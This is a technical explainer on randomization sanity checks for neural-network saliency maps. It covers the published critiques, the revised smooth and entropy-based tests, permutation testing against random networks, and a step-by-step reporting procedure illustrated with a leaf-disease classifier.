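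A saliency map that doesn't depend on the network's weights fails the randomization check, but it could still be useful for studying the architecture. Even before training, a network's architecture favors some patterns over others. Researchers have used randomly initialized networks to remove noise from a picture or fill in missing parts, with no training data other than the picture itself.

Sixt and colleagues give a medical example where ignoring the later layers may do little harm. Alzheimer's disease affects the whole brain, local, low-level features in brain scans already predict it, and there is little conflicting evidence to separate. A map of what the early layers respond to could be good enough in this case, but one would need to know this about the disease beforehand.

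Guided backpropagation remains the standard example of a method that fails the randomization checks, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) still use it that way. The experiments may not justify every such judgment, since Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounded the results.

Passing a randomization test is much less informative than failing one. For the three-pixel model, a faulty program might return the gradient in reverse order, as (0, −1, 2) instead of (2, −1, 0). It would pass the weight-randomization test because its maps would change whenever the weights changed, yet it would give the highest score to the one pixel that has no effect on the output.

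Gupta and Arora show how a small change can make a failing method pass. They compute gradient times input for every class and compare the scores at each pixel. They keep a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. They set all other scores to zero. If the chosen class gives three pixels scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, and the only other class gives them 0.3, 0.4 and −0.1, the map becomes (0.5, 0, −0.3).

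With random weights, the chosen class is as likely as any other to have the highest or the lowest score. In an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, each would happen about once in 1,000 times, so only about 300 of the 150,528 scores in a 224 by 224 color map would remain. In the experiments on VGG-19, the map was indeed almost blank as soon as the output layer was randomized, and the bird was no longer visible.

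The new method passes because competition erases the outline when the weights are random. Passing doesn't show that it keeps the right pixels when the weights are trained. A pixel that strongly supports both "junco" and "robin" is set to zero in the "junco" map if it supports "robin" slightly more, even though deleting it could lower the junco score considerably. Gupta and Arora judged the new maps for the trained network by eye and found them comparable in quality to gradient times input maps.

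## Why a method can pass or fail for the wrong reason

A method can pass a randomization test and still be wrong, like the program that returned the gradient in reverse order. It can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the method, such as the choice of images, network or similarity score. Critics have pointed out both problems since 2018. Their arguments matter because many papers use the test to rank methods, with the one whose maps change most in first place.

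### Random numbers would win the ranking

Binder and colleagues worked out which maps would win if SSIM is the similarity score. The proof holds the maps' means in each window fixed and assumes that the covariance isn't negative, so the maps don't tend to vary in opposite directions. The expected SSIM is then lowest at a covariance of zero, where it is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

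Independent noise has a covariance of zero. For the two patches used to introduce SSIM, with variances of 0.04 and $C_2 = 0.0009$, a covariance of zero gives a score of 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01, compared with 0.51 when the covariance was 0.02. A method that returned random numbers would therefore look about as sensitive to the weights as a method can be.

The assumption about covariance hardly limits the result. A slightly negative covariance (here −0.00045) would bring the score to exactly zero, but noise already scores within 0.01 of zero on average. In a single window of 5 by 5 pixels, SSIM often differs from zero by 0.2, because two patches of noise can resemble or oppose each other by chance. These deviations cancel over the thousands of windows in a map.

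Other scores have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for rank correlation, and for the mean squared difference between maps after dividing each by its root mean square. A higher squared difference means more change, and noise scores 2 if the maps' means are close to zero. This is the highest value possible without negative covariance. In the experiments, the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2, which Binder and colleagues regard as a sign that these maps are very noisy.

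Noise can even make a method that ignores the model rank above one that doesn't. Suppose the first method draws the outline of the image whatever the weights are, but adds noise that makes up 90 percent of the map's variance. If the total variance is 0.04, the covariance between its maps before and after randomization is 0.004, and their SSIM is 0.11. The second method has no noise, and 70 percent of the variance in its maps comes from the weights. With the same total variance, its covariance is 0.012 and its SSIM is 0.31. The first method ranks higher because a lower SSIM is taken as a sign of greater sensitivity to the weights, although its maps reliably show only the outline.

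Running a method twice on the same network would detect a random number generator, because the two maps would differ, but it wouldn't detect how erratic the gradient is, because the same network always gives the same gradient map. A different network can give a very different one. According to Woerl and colleagues' figures, gradient maps from two separately trained networks of about equal accuracy have a cosine similarity of only about 0.26. Part of a large change after randomization is therefore what we would see if we replaced one good network with another.

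Independent noise lowers similarity, so it can explain an undeserved pass. It can't explain why a method's maps stay the same.

### Some parts of a faithful map should stay the same

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful method should not get a perfect score when only the upper layers are random. They write the network as

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ for the upper layers with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, nothing built on top of $\phi$ can respond to it either. Suppose $\phi$ passes on only $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ from an image of three pixels. A faithful map then gives the third pixel zero both before and after randomization.

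Pixels that the lower layers ignore can keep a similarity score high. If the lower layers ignored 60 percent of the pixels in a large image, and the other pixels' scores before and after randomization were unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute scores would be about 0.92.

Binder and colleagues looked for this effect in a real network. They kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12, randomized the layers above it five times and computed LRP maps. Faces, hats, the outline of a fish and a golf ball stood out before and after randomization, while a lake, skin and grass stayed faint. These plain surfaces were already faint in a map that explained only the activations at layer 12, as the argument predicts.

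Using LRP weakens this evidence. Sixt and colleagues had shown that several versions of LRP largely ignore the later layers, and such a version would also give similar maps before and after. Covering the lake and measuring how much each network's output changes would test more directly whether the networks ignore it.

Features that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues consider a single unit whose weights come from a normal distribution around zero. Its inputs fall into $n_L$ strong activations and $n_S$ weak ones, and every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. When the strong inputs' total contribution is positive, the weak inputs' total exceeds it with a probability of at most

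$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For $K = 10$, this probability is 3.2 percent when there are equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and 9.3 percent when there are nine times as many weak inputs as strong ones. Binder and colleagues estimate that these probabilities are also low in practice, using activations from three trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images.

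The theorem is about the size of a contribution. The contribution's sign is still random, since random weights are as likely to make a strong feature count against a class as for it. The theorem therefore predicts similar maps if they show absolute values, but not if they keep the signs.

It also applies only to maps that measure contributions, such as gradient times input. For an active unit, the plain gradient is the random weight, regardless of how strong the input is. A gradient map may therefore change much more after randomization than a gradient times input map, even if both are faithful.

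The argument also applies to the outline of the junco that remains when all the weights are random. In that case, the pixel values take the place of the strong and weak activations. A bright pixel usually contributes more than a dark one to the sums in the first layer, so a map that shows the bird may describe the random network correctly, even though a developer can't use it to learn what the network learned in training.

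### Signals that bypass the random layer

Many networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer. Suppose a class score is 10, with 8 points coming through the skip connection and 2 from the layer. If randomizing the layer turns the 2 into −1, the score is still 7, and a faithful map should change only a little.

Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, and plotted the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after for three ImageNet photographs. The scores remained clearly correlated. LRP can separate the part of the map that comes through the skip connection from the part that comes through the layer. When they randomized one convolutional layer near the output, the skip connection's part hardly changed. The layer's part changed a lot but was weaker, so the complete map looked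 much as before.

This is a good reason not to expect a large change when only one layer is random. It is less relevant to the cascade, which randomizes the output layer first. Signals that bypass other layers still have to pass through random output weights before they reach a class score. By the end of the cascade, no trained features remain, so what the lower layers learned can't explain a map that stays the same.

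### The conflict with occlusion

Binder and colleagues started from the observation that randomization and occlusion tests ranked methods very differently. They compared methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet images. For the occlusion test, they took the 30 regions with the highest average scores in each map, replaced them one after another with a blurred copy and recorded how the predicted probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation and LRP did poorly on the randomization test.

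Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test is unsuitable for ranking methods. Five of the six authors had helped introduce LRP, one of the methods that benefit from this conclusion. This does not affect their proofs, but it is a reason to look closely at the occlusion test.

Blurring hardly changes a patch of plain sky, but it destroys edges and texture. An edge detector would therefore select the regions that blurring damages most, and any method whose maps trace edges would share this advantage. The comparison didn't include an edge detector, so the size of the advantage is unknown. ImageNet photographs also tend to show one main object, and blurring that object lowers the predicted probability even if the method would have marked the same object for every class.

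*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* gives one explanation for both test results. It proves that, in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, guided backpropagation and related methods return approximately a copy of the image. Nie and colleagues had shown this for guided backpropagation with normally distributed weights, but the newer proof also covers RectGrad and one LRP rule, and it needs weaker assumptions. Maps that approximately copy the image look clear, score well when occlusion removes the object, and change little when the network's weights are randomized. If this explanation is right, good occlusion scores don't show that the randomization test was wrong about these methods.

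Some of the evidence against these methods doesn't involve random weights. Sixt and colleagues used an ordinary trained network and got nearly identical LRP maps for the cat and the spaniel, so the objections to randomization checks don't apply to that result.

### One object in the middle of the picture

A trained and an untrained network may also respond to the same object because the image contains little else. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue this about MNIST in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, since the digit is the only object in each image. The correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. If the untrained network also represents the digit well, its map could reasonably highlight it too, so similar maps wouldn't be evidence against the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a milder version of this problem in ImageNet.

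A random network can plausibly represent a digit well. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded the full study, cites an experiment with an untrained convolutional network with three hidden layers. Features from this network were good enough to classify MNIST digits with 2 percent error.

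Yona and Greenfeld describe the problem as confounding, because the task determines both the images and what the trained network learns. Their remedy is to consider several tasks $t$ that image $x$ could belong to, and average the change in the map:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency method, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. "Confounding" may not be the right word, because the original test compares two maps of the same image, which rules out differences between images. The formula is more useful as a reminder that randomization may change a method's maps on one task but not on another.

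To show this, they designed tasks in which the trained network should respond to something different from a random one.

| Images | What the network had to predict | Maps from the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, half of them without their bottom half | Whether the digit is complete | Clearly different from the random network's |
| Digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added | The added shape (one network) or the digit (another) | Highlight the object that determines the label |
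| Two small photographs in one picture, such as an espresso and a baboon | The class of one of them, always from the same group of five classes | Highlight only the relevant photograph |

The networks trained on digits with added shapes reached 99 percent test accuracy, and the network trained on pairs of photographs reached about 77 percent. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both gave accurate maps in the two tasks with several objects. In the pictures with an espresso and a baboon, a random network's maps highlighted both photographs, as did the maps of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet but not on the pairs.

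These results show that guided backpropagation can distinguish a trained network from a random one. However, the evidence consists of example maps, and the randomization test was meant to replace judging maps by eye. Adebayo and colleagues reported the contrasting result, that guided backpropagation maps for ordinary digits don't change under randomization, but the bug in their code may have caused it.

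The experiments also don't show that guided backpropagation uses the later layers, because the trained and random networks differed in every layer and Nie and colleagues had already found that the early layers affect these maps. The early and middle layers of a network trained to ignore the baboon may stop passing on the baboon's features. Guided backpropagation could then highlight the espresso correctly and still give nearly the same map for every class.

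Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a method whose maps don't depend on that model. They worry that a carefully designed test may be too easy to pass. Under their formula, a change on a single task is usually enough to pass. They treat the ordinary task and the task with half digits as equally likely. For an image of a complete digit, the formula then gives the ordinary task a weight of ⅔, because that task contains twice as many complete digits as the other. A method whose maps never changed on the ordinary task would still pass if they changed on the half-digit task, which has the remaining weight of ⅓.

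### Images and text

Kokhlikyan and colleagues asked whether the test gives the same results for text. They randomized an Inception image network and BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. They explained both with integrated gradients, with and without the multiplication by $x - x'$. For images, the multiplication kept the outline visible, while maps without it looked random from the third step of the cascade. For text, both versions changed, and the median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero.

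Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to random weights for text than for images. Part of this difference arises because their main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they computed the rank correlation with signs for both, the results agreed. The correlations were close to zero, though they varied more for text. The difference lies in the visible pattern that a photograph leaves in its map, which a list of word scores doesn't have.

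They also found that maps may change for a reason unrelated to what the network learned. Integrated gradients approximates an integral by a sum, and the sum becomes less accurate if the output changes erratically between the sampled points. To measure such errors, they used infidelity, which is roughly the squared error when a map's scores are used to predict changes in the output. For integrated gradients with the multiplication, infidelity rose from 2.8 in the original Inception network to about 1,200 after two steps of the cascade and 12.7 million after three.

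They suspect that random weights made the network's function much less smooth, and replacing ReLU with a smoother function reduced the error. Some of the increase could also come from larger outputs, since infidelity isn't corrected for scale. But if the sum is inaccurate, the map changes partly because the calculation has failed, and that change is still counted in the method's favor.

### How the similarity score can decide the result

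The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues reported that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped introduce integrated gradients, replied that the result for that method came from how the study processed the scores.

Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values before computing the rank correlation, so the zeros that the maps shared in the black background pushed the correlation close to 1. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading randomization on 50 digits and computed the correlation in three ways.

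| How they computed the rank correlation | Result after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that aren't black | About 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | 0.0 |

The middle value stays above zero because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the image. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by random numbers instead of gradients, the average correlation between two such products was 0.424, close to the value for the random networks. Unrelated gradients should therefore give a correlation of about 0.4 here. For the same reason, *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a model of the Earth system, compares randomized models with each other as a control.

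In pictures that kept the signs, parts of an 8 switched between positive and negative as the randomization progressed. The trained network's maps tended to highlight whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. The sum of the scores also fell toward zero, because it equals the change in output between the black image and the digit, and the random networks' outputs were small. Normalizing the pictures hides this drop. But the sum depends on the size of the random weights, so a small sum isn't a reliable sign of a random network.

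Sundararajan and Taly are right that a test of integrated gradients should keep the signs, which have a clear meaning for this method. They claim only that the workshop paper hadn't shown the maps to be untrustworthy, and their experiments cover one method and one dataset.

Keeping the signs can also let a bad method pass. Sixt and colleagues noticed that randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an entire LRP map without changing its pattern. If this happened in half of the random draws, the signed rank correlations of 1 and −1 would average zero, and the method would appear to pass perfectly. So they also compared the original with the reversed map and used the higher SSIM.

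Cosine similarity can be high even when randomization has changed a map substantially. It is high for smooth maps without negative scores because it counts their shared average. Two unrelated maps whose scores vary by about 20 percent around the same average have a cosine similarity of 0.96. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the built-in map of a network for medical images and found a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomization. The ranks of the image patches had a negative correlation, and the top 10 percent of patches overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10.

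Shapes taken from the image can have a similar effect on HOG. LIME and KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP values) give one score to each superpixel, a group of neighboring pixels that look alike. In *Playing the network backward*, their maps had a HOG correlation of about 0.86 after complete randomization of VGG-16, although their rank correlation was low. The software computes the superpixels from the image, so their borders stay in place even if all the scores change.

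On a fully random ResNet-50, the same methods returned completely flat maps because the output no longer depended on the superpixels. Similarity scores aren't well defined for a flat map, so the paper sets the similarity to 0. This is reasonable here, but it means a method can get the best possible result by returning a flat map.

### Changing a method until it passes

Gupta and Arora's competition rule keeps a pixel's positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one. The rule passes the randomization check because it nearly empties the map when the weights are random. Passing for this reason doesn't show whether its maps for trained networks are more faithful.

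Gupta and Arora justify the rule by treating a pixel's scores as votes. If a pixel supports "robin" more than "junco", but the network chose "junco", the pixel seems a poor reason for that choice. An example with two pixels shows when this reasoning works. The numbers are each pixel's contributions to the class scores.

| Class | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junco | 3 | 2 | 5 |
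| Robin | 1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Soup bowl | 3.2 | −4 | −0.8 |

If junco competes only with robin, its map becomes (3, 0). This map explains the junco score less well than the original map (3, 2), because removing the second pixel would lower the score by 2. But it better explains why junco beats robin, because the first pixel adds 2 points to junco's 1.9-point lead and the second subtracts only 0.1.

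Adding the soup bowl class makes the map blank. Soup bowl has by far the lowest class score, but it scores 3.2 at the first pixel, so the rule removes that pixel from the junco map, even though it is the pixel that gives junco its lead over robin. Subtracting the robin scores from the junco scores would have shown which pixels give junco that lead without discarding anything.

Gupta and Arora argue on theoretical grounds that competition leaves enough of a trained network's map intact. The chosen class has a high score, so its gradient must be correlated with the image. In simulations with two classes, a substantial part of the total remained. They also note that each class may rely on only a fraction of the pixels. If every class uses 20 percent, two classes would compete for only about 4 percent.

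This estimate doesn't apply to ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, each relying on an independently chosen 20 percent of the pixels, about 200 other classes would compete for any given pixel. The published maps did keep the visible object, so the classes in a real network evidently aren't independent. But this conclusion is based on how the maps look, and the paper doesn't report a removal test that compares them before and after competition.

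*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with the same first and last authors, provides tests that could help. The tests keep a map's highest-scoring pixels, turn the rest gray and record the network's probability for a class, averaged over different numbers of kept pixels. Under the paper's definitions, a map is complete (in a different sense from the completeness of integrated gradients) if this average is not far below the probability for the full image. It is sound if the average is not far above that probability, so that the map doesn't create evidence for a class to which the network gives a low probability.

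In one example, a network gave an image a 13 percent probability of showing a desktop computer. One method's map for that class raised the average to 29 percent, so its soundness was 0.13/0.29, or 0.45. In the paper's main comparison, gradient times input had a completeness of 0.56 and a soundness of 0.80, compared with 0.38 and 0.69 for random maps. The comparison doesn't include the competitive version, so it can't show whether competition improved the maps.

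Gupta and colleagues also found a way to score well on soundness without producing better explanations. A method can compute a map for the most probable class and return the same map for every other class. That map provides little evidence for unlikely classes, so soundness rises. When they tried this with their own method, soundness improved considerably and completeness didn't fall.

Even an edge detector could pass the weight-randomization test if it were changed slightly. Suppose a program returns the edges of the image if the network is at least 50 percent confident in its prediction, and a blank map otherwise. A network with 1,000 classes and a random output layer will rarely be that confident, so most maps go blank. The program passes because its maps depend on the weights, but it still returns only the edges for every image that the trained network classifies confidently.

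### Pass or fail, but no ranking

One result of the test still holds despite these arguments. If every weight is random and the class scores have changed, but a method still gives the pixels the same scores, then its map can't explain the class scores. Trained features can't be the reason the map stayed the same, because none are left. A single object in the picture could explain why two maps look alike, but not why their pixel scores are identical across many images and random draws. Binder and colleagues accept this use of the test. They recommend it as a binary check of whether randomization affects the maps at all, not as a way to choose between methods that pass.

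Some papers still rank methods by how much their maps change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) mentions the shortcomings that Binder and colleagues describe, then randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 and says the version of its method with the lowest similarity performs "best". Random numbers would have done at least as well on this measure. The convolutional layers also keep their trained weights in this experiment, so a faithful map may well have to stay partly the same.

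## Revised tests, and how to run and report one

Binder and colleagues would use the weight-randomization test only to check whether a method's maps change at all. Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test so that the size of the change would be more informative. They introduced two revised tests in a 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas and experiments. Two of its four authors also co-wrote the critique by Binder and colleagues.

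### Averaging the maps before comparing them

The smooth test adds noise to the image, as SmoothGrad does, and averages the maps of the noisy copies. Only then does it compare the trained network with the randomized one:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \text{sim}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x+g_i;\theta),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x+g_i;\theta^{(k)})\Big)$$

Averaging copies of a map addresses the objection that noise can earn a method a good score. The method that draws only the outline of the image got an SSIM of just 0.11 because noise made up 90 percent of its maps' variance. If the noise is independent from one copy to the next, averaging 50 copies cuts the noise variance to a fiftieth. The outline then makes up 85 percent of the remaining variance, and SSIM rises to about 0.85. The noiseless method whose maps mostly depended on the weights stays at about 0.3, so the two methods now rank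 correctly.

Hedström and colleagues ran the smooth test on 1,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using seven saliency methods and SSIM. Averaging over 50 copies made the gradient and SmoothGrad look much less sensitive to the weights, but hardly affected guided backpropagation or LRP with positive contributions only. Noise had evidently helped the gradient methods, but it didn't explain most of the gap between methods. The largest difference in SSIM shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Using 300 copies instead of 50 changed little.

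Averaging over noisy images removes only the noise that varies with the input and doesn't reduce the variation between separately trained networks that Woerl and colleagues measured. The smooth test also scores a smoothed map rather than the map a user sees. A smoothed gradient map is a SmoothGrad map, so the result provides little information about the plain gradient.

Anyone repeating the test should state the noise level in the units of the input. The paper gives it as 0.2 divided by the range of pixel values, while SmoothGrad's usual rule is 0.2 times the range. For a range of 4.4, these come to 0.05 and 0.88.

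Hedström and colleagues also reversed the order of randomization, starting with the layer closest to the image, which prevents trained lower layers from keeping part of a faithful map the same. In either order, randomizing one layer was enough to reduce accuracy to about 0.1 percent, which is chance for 1,000 classes. But SSIM fell faster when the lowest layer was randomized first. Maps from guided backpropagation and from LRP with positive contributions, which had hardly changed in the usual order, now changed clearly.

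The paper counts this as better performance by the saliency methods. Another possible explanation is that both methods depend on the early layers and largely ignore the later ones. If so, starting the randomization at the image hides the fault that the original order exposed. A developer who wants to know whether a map explains one class rather than another still has to start at the output.

### Comparing complexity instead of similarity

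The efficient test randomizes the whole network at once and doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. If $\theta'$ stands for the random weights and $H$ for the histogram entropy of a map, the score is the relative rise in entropy:

$$q_{\text{eff}} = \frac{H\big(E(x;\theta')\big) - H\big(E(x;\theta)\big)}{H\big(E(x;\theta)\big)}$$

To compute a map's entropy, Hedström and colleagues sort its scores into 100 bins and use the natural logarithm. If entropy rises from 2 to 3, the test score is 0.5. They reason that a fully random network spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes, so a faithful map of it should contain less information and look more disordered.

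This meets several objections. A method that returns random numbers has about the same entropy before and after, so it scores close to 0 instead of ranking first. No trained lower layers remain, and the histogram keeps the signs. The test also takes little compute, because it needs only two maps per image.

But histogram entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are, so the efficient test has the same weakness. In the three-pixel model, random weights changed the gradient from (2, −1, 0) to (−1, 2, 1). Both maps have three different values, so both have an entropy of ln 3 and the correct gradient scores 0. The map that only shows brightness, (1, 3, 5), also scores 0. A map whose highlights all moved from the dog to the sky would score 0 too if its values stayed the same.

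The score is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose a map's pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and fill all 100 bins, for an entropy of 4.6. Raising one pixel to 100 widens the bins, so the other values fall into two of them and the entropy drops to 0.69. If the trained network's map has such an outlier and the random network's map doesn't, the score is 5.6, even if every other pixel has the same value in both maps.

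Dividing by the original entropy also gives methods different maximum scores. With 100 bins, entropy can't exceed 4.6, so a map that starts at 2.3 can score up to 1, while one that starts at 4 can only reach 0.15.

A method that returns a flat map for the random network could get the best possible result in the similarity test, but it gets the worst one here, a score of −1, because a flat map has an entropy of 0. Gupta and Arora's competition rule would also score close to −1, because it nearly empties the map. Yet a blank map may reasonably describe a network whose output no longer depends on the image.

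Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient test to ten saliency methods and a control that returned uniform random scores. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and small networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing. No method was consistently best, and the rankings differed greatly from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation, for example, now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. The random control got lower scores than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP with the $\epsilon$ rule ranked slightly below it.

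None of the methods reached the theoretical limit for random scores either, and the paper concludes that all of them do poorly in absolute terms. That seems too harsh, because if the limit is the entropy of evenly spread scores, 4.6, even pure noise would fall short of it if normally distributed. Such noise has an entropy of about 3.9 for a 224 by 224 map, because most scores fall into the middle bins.

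Hedström and colleagues checked whether the revised tests are more reliable by disturbing the images or the networks. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and rankings after a slight disturbance, but different scores and rankings after a severe one. They used a framework that Hedström and others had developed earlier, which rates how well a test meets these requirements with a single number from 0 to 1. The table averages the published results over four groups of saliency methods.

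| Test | Digits and clothing | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Smooth | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Efficient | 0.67 | 0.62 |

One of the revised tests ranked first in all 16 individual settings, but on ImageNet the gains are smaller than the typical standard deviation of about 0.05. A reliable test also doesn't necessarily measure faithfulness.

### Testing against a set of random networks

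Another way to make the result interpretable is to check how unusual it would be for a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it did not correct for testing many regions at once. The paper argues that interpretability research produces similar false discoveries and that researchers should test their findings against randomized networks.

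For a saliency method, the experimenter first chooses a statistic $T$, such as the share of maps whose highest score lies on the object. The next step is to compute it for the trained network, giving $T_0$, and for $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights. If a high value is the interesting one, the usual formula for the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_0\}}{B + 1}$$

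If the trained network were just another random one, it would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking. With 20 random networks, it would come first by luck one time in 21, so the p-value can't be smaller than 1/21, or 0.048. If three of the 20 did at least as well as the trained network, the p-value would be 4/21, or 0.19. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 random networks.

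This version handles both awkward cases. An edge detector gives the same statistic for every network, so its p-value is 1. A random number generator gets a p-value of 0.048 only one time in 21, no matter how little its maps resemble each other.

The experimenter can also test similarity this way. For each of the 21 networks, the experimenter computes the average similarity between its map and the other 20 maps. The p-value is small only if the trained network's average is unusually low. If the random networks' maps differ from each other as much as they differ from the trained network's map, its average will not be unusually low.

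A small p-value would show that a network with weights drawn that way is unlikely to produce the trained network's statistic. This is evidence that the map responds to something about the trained weights, but it doesn't show which layers matter, whether the effect is large or whether the map is faithful. For example, the program that returns edges only when the network is confident would easily reach a p-value of 0.048 if the statistic were the share of maps that aren't blank.

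The result also depends on the choice of random networks. If their weights are so small that the output barely changes with the image, almost any trained network will stand out from them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore suggests other comparisons, including networks with only one block randomized, networks trained on shuffled labels and partly trained versions of the same network. Beating a half-trained network is much stronger evidence than beating a random one that a map shows what the rest of the training added.

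Twenty random networks are too few for a study that makes many comparisons. If a study tests seven methods with four statistics each and the 28 tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets a p-value of 0.048 or lower by luck is about 75 percent. The usual correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 28, and a p-value can get that low only with 559 or more random networks.

The paper demonstrates the idea on probing, which trains a small classifier to read information from a network's internal activations. Testing against random networks removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper still calls this correction a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. One of its examples is that images can be altered to change a saliency map arbitrarily while the output stays the same.

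### A procedure

The following order avoids most of the known mistakes.

1. Fix the rendering before computing any scores. Write down how the software pools channels, treats signs and normalizes, and use the same steps for every network. If a method needs different treatment, give the reason. Hedström and colleagues, for instance, took absolute values for SmoothGrad but kept the signs of integrated gradients.

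2. Choose what to randomize according to the claim. Randomizing the whole network shows whether the map depends on the weights at all. Randomizing the output layer alone, or working down from it, shows whether the map depends on what distinguishes one class from another. If that is the claim, also compare the trained network's maps for two different classes, which avoids random weights altogether.

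3. Confirm that the output changed. Accuracy should fall to chance, but this isn't sufficient, because class scores can stay correlated with the original ones when signals bypass the random layer. Report that correlation too. Explain the same class before and after, since the random network will usually predict another one.

4. Repeat the randomization with several seeds, and report the spread across networks separately from the spread across images. A thousand images explained with one random network still tell us about only one random network. Compare the random networks' maps with each other as well.

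5. Add two controls and run them through the same software. An edge detector should come out as completely unchanged, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test. Noise drawn afresh for each map shows what score a method can get without any information. For methods that multiply by the input, the image times random numbers is a better control than plain edges, because it shows how much similarity the multiplication alone produces.

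6. Report similarity with signs and without. If the two differ, look at whether individual pixels changed sign or the whole map was reversed, since a reversed map has the same pattern as before.

7. Add a removal test, with its own controls. In the results that *Hidden Monotonicity* reports for VGG-16, a random map scored 0.203 on the shorter of two pixel-removal tests, where higher is better. Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) and occlusion each scored 0.130. The random map also beat both on the longer test. This fits the concern that scattered deletions harm a network wherever they fall, and without the random map the two methods' low scores would have been hard to interpret.

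Cost is rarely a reason to skip the seeds, because none of this requires retraining unless the experimenter also shuffles the labels.

### Reading a result for diseased leaves

*FedXCrop* (Saini, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026) includes a randomization check of a kind now common in applied papers. The study is mainly about federated learning, in which several farms train a shared model without pooling their images, but the researchers ran the check on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network trained in the ordinary way. It identified 38 classes of healthy and diseased leaves with 99.4 percent accuracy.

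They randomized the network from the classifier layer downward and computed the rank correlation between each new map and the original. They ran the check on 40 images, all of apple leaves.

| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
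| Also blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the classifier learned. The table supports a narrower conclusion. The image is the same in every row, so image structure alone can't explain why the correlation drops from 0.81 to 0.32 when blocks 14 to 17 become random. Most of the correlation that remained before that step must have depended on trained features in those blocks or below. Image structure and architecture together account for a correlation closer to the 0.26 in the bottom row.

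A correlation of 0.75 in the top row is still a problem for a grower who wants to know why the network predicted apple scab rather than black rot. The classifier layer makes that prediction, and replacing it hardly changed the map. But SmoothGrad used absolute values here, and the layers below kept their trained weights. Even a faithful unsigned map might have to stay similar under those conditions, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the similarity is a fault.

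Grad-CAM's lower correlation in the top row follows largely from its formula. This network averages each feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ cells and passes the averages to a linear classifier with weights $w_{ck}$. The derivative of the class score with respect to every cell is therefore $w_{ck}/Z$, and the map is

$$E_{\text{GC}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_{ck} A^k\Big)$$

Randomizing the classifier layer replaces every $w_{ck}$, so the map will almost certainly change. But the feature maps stay the same, which probably explains much of the remaining 0.39.

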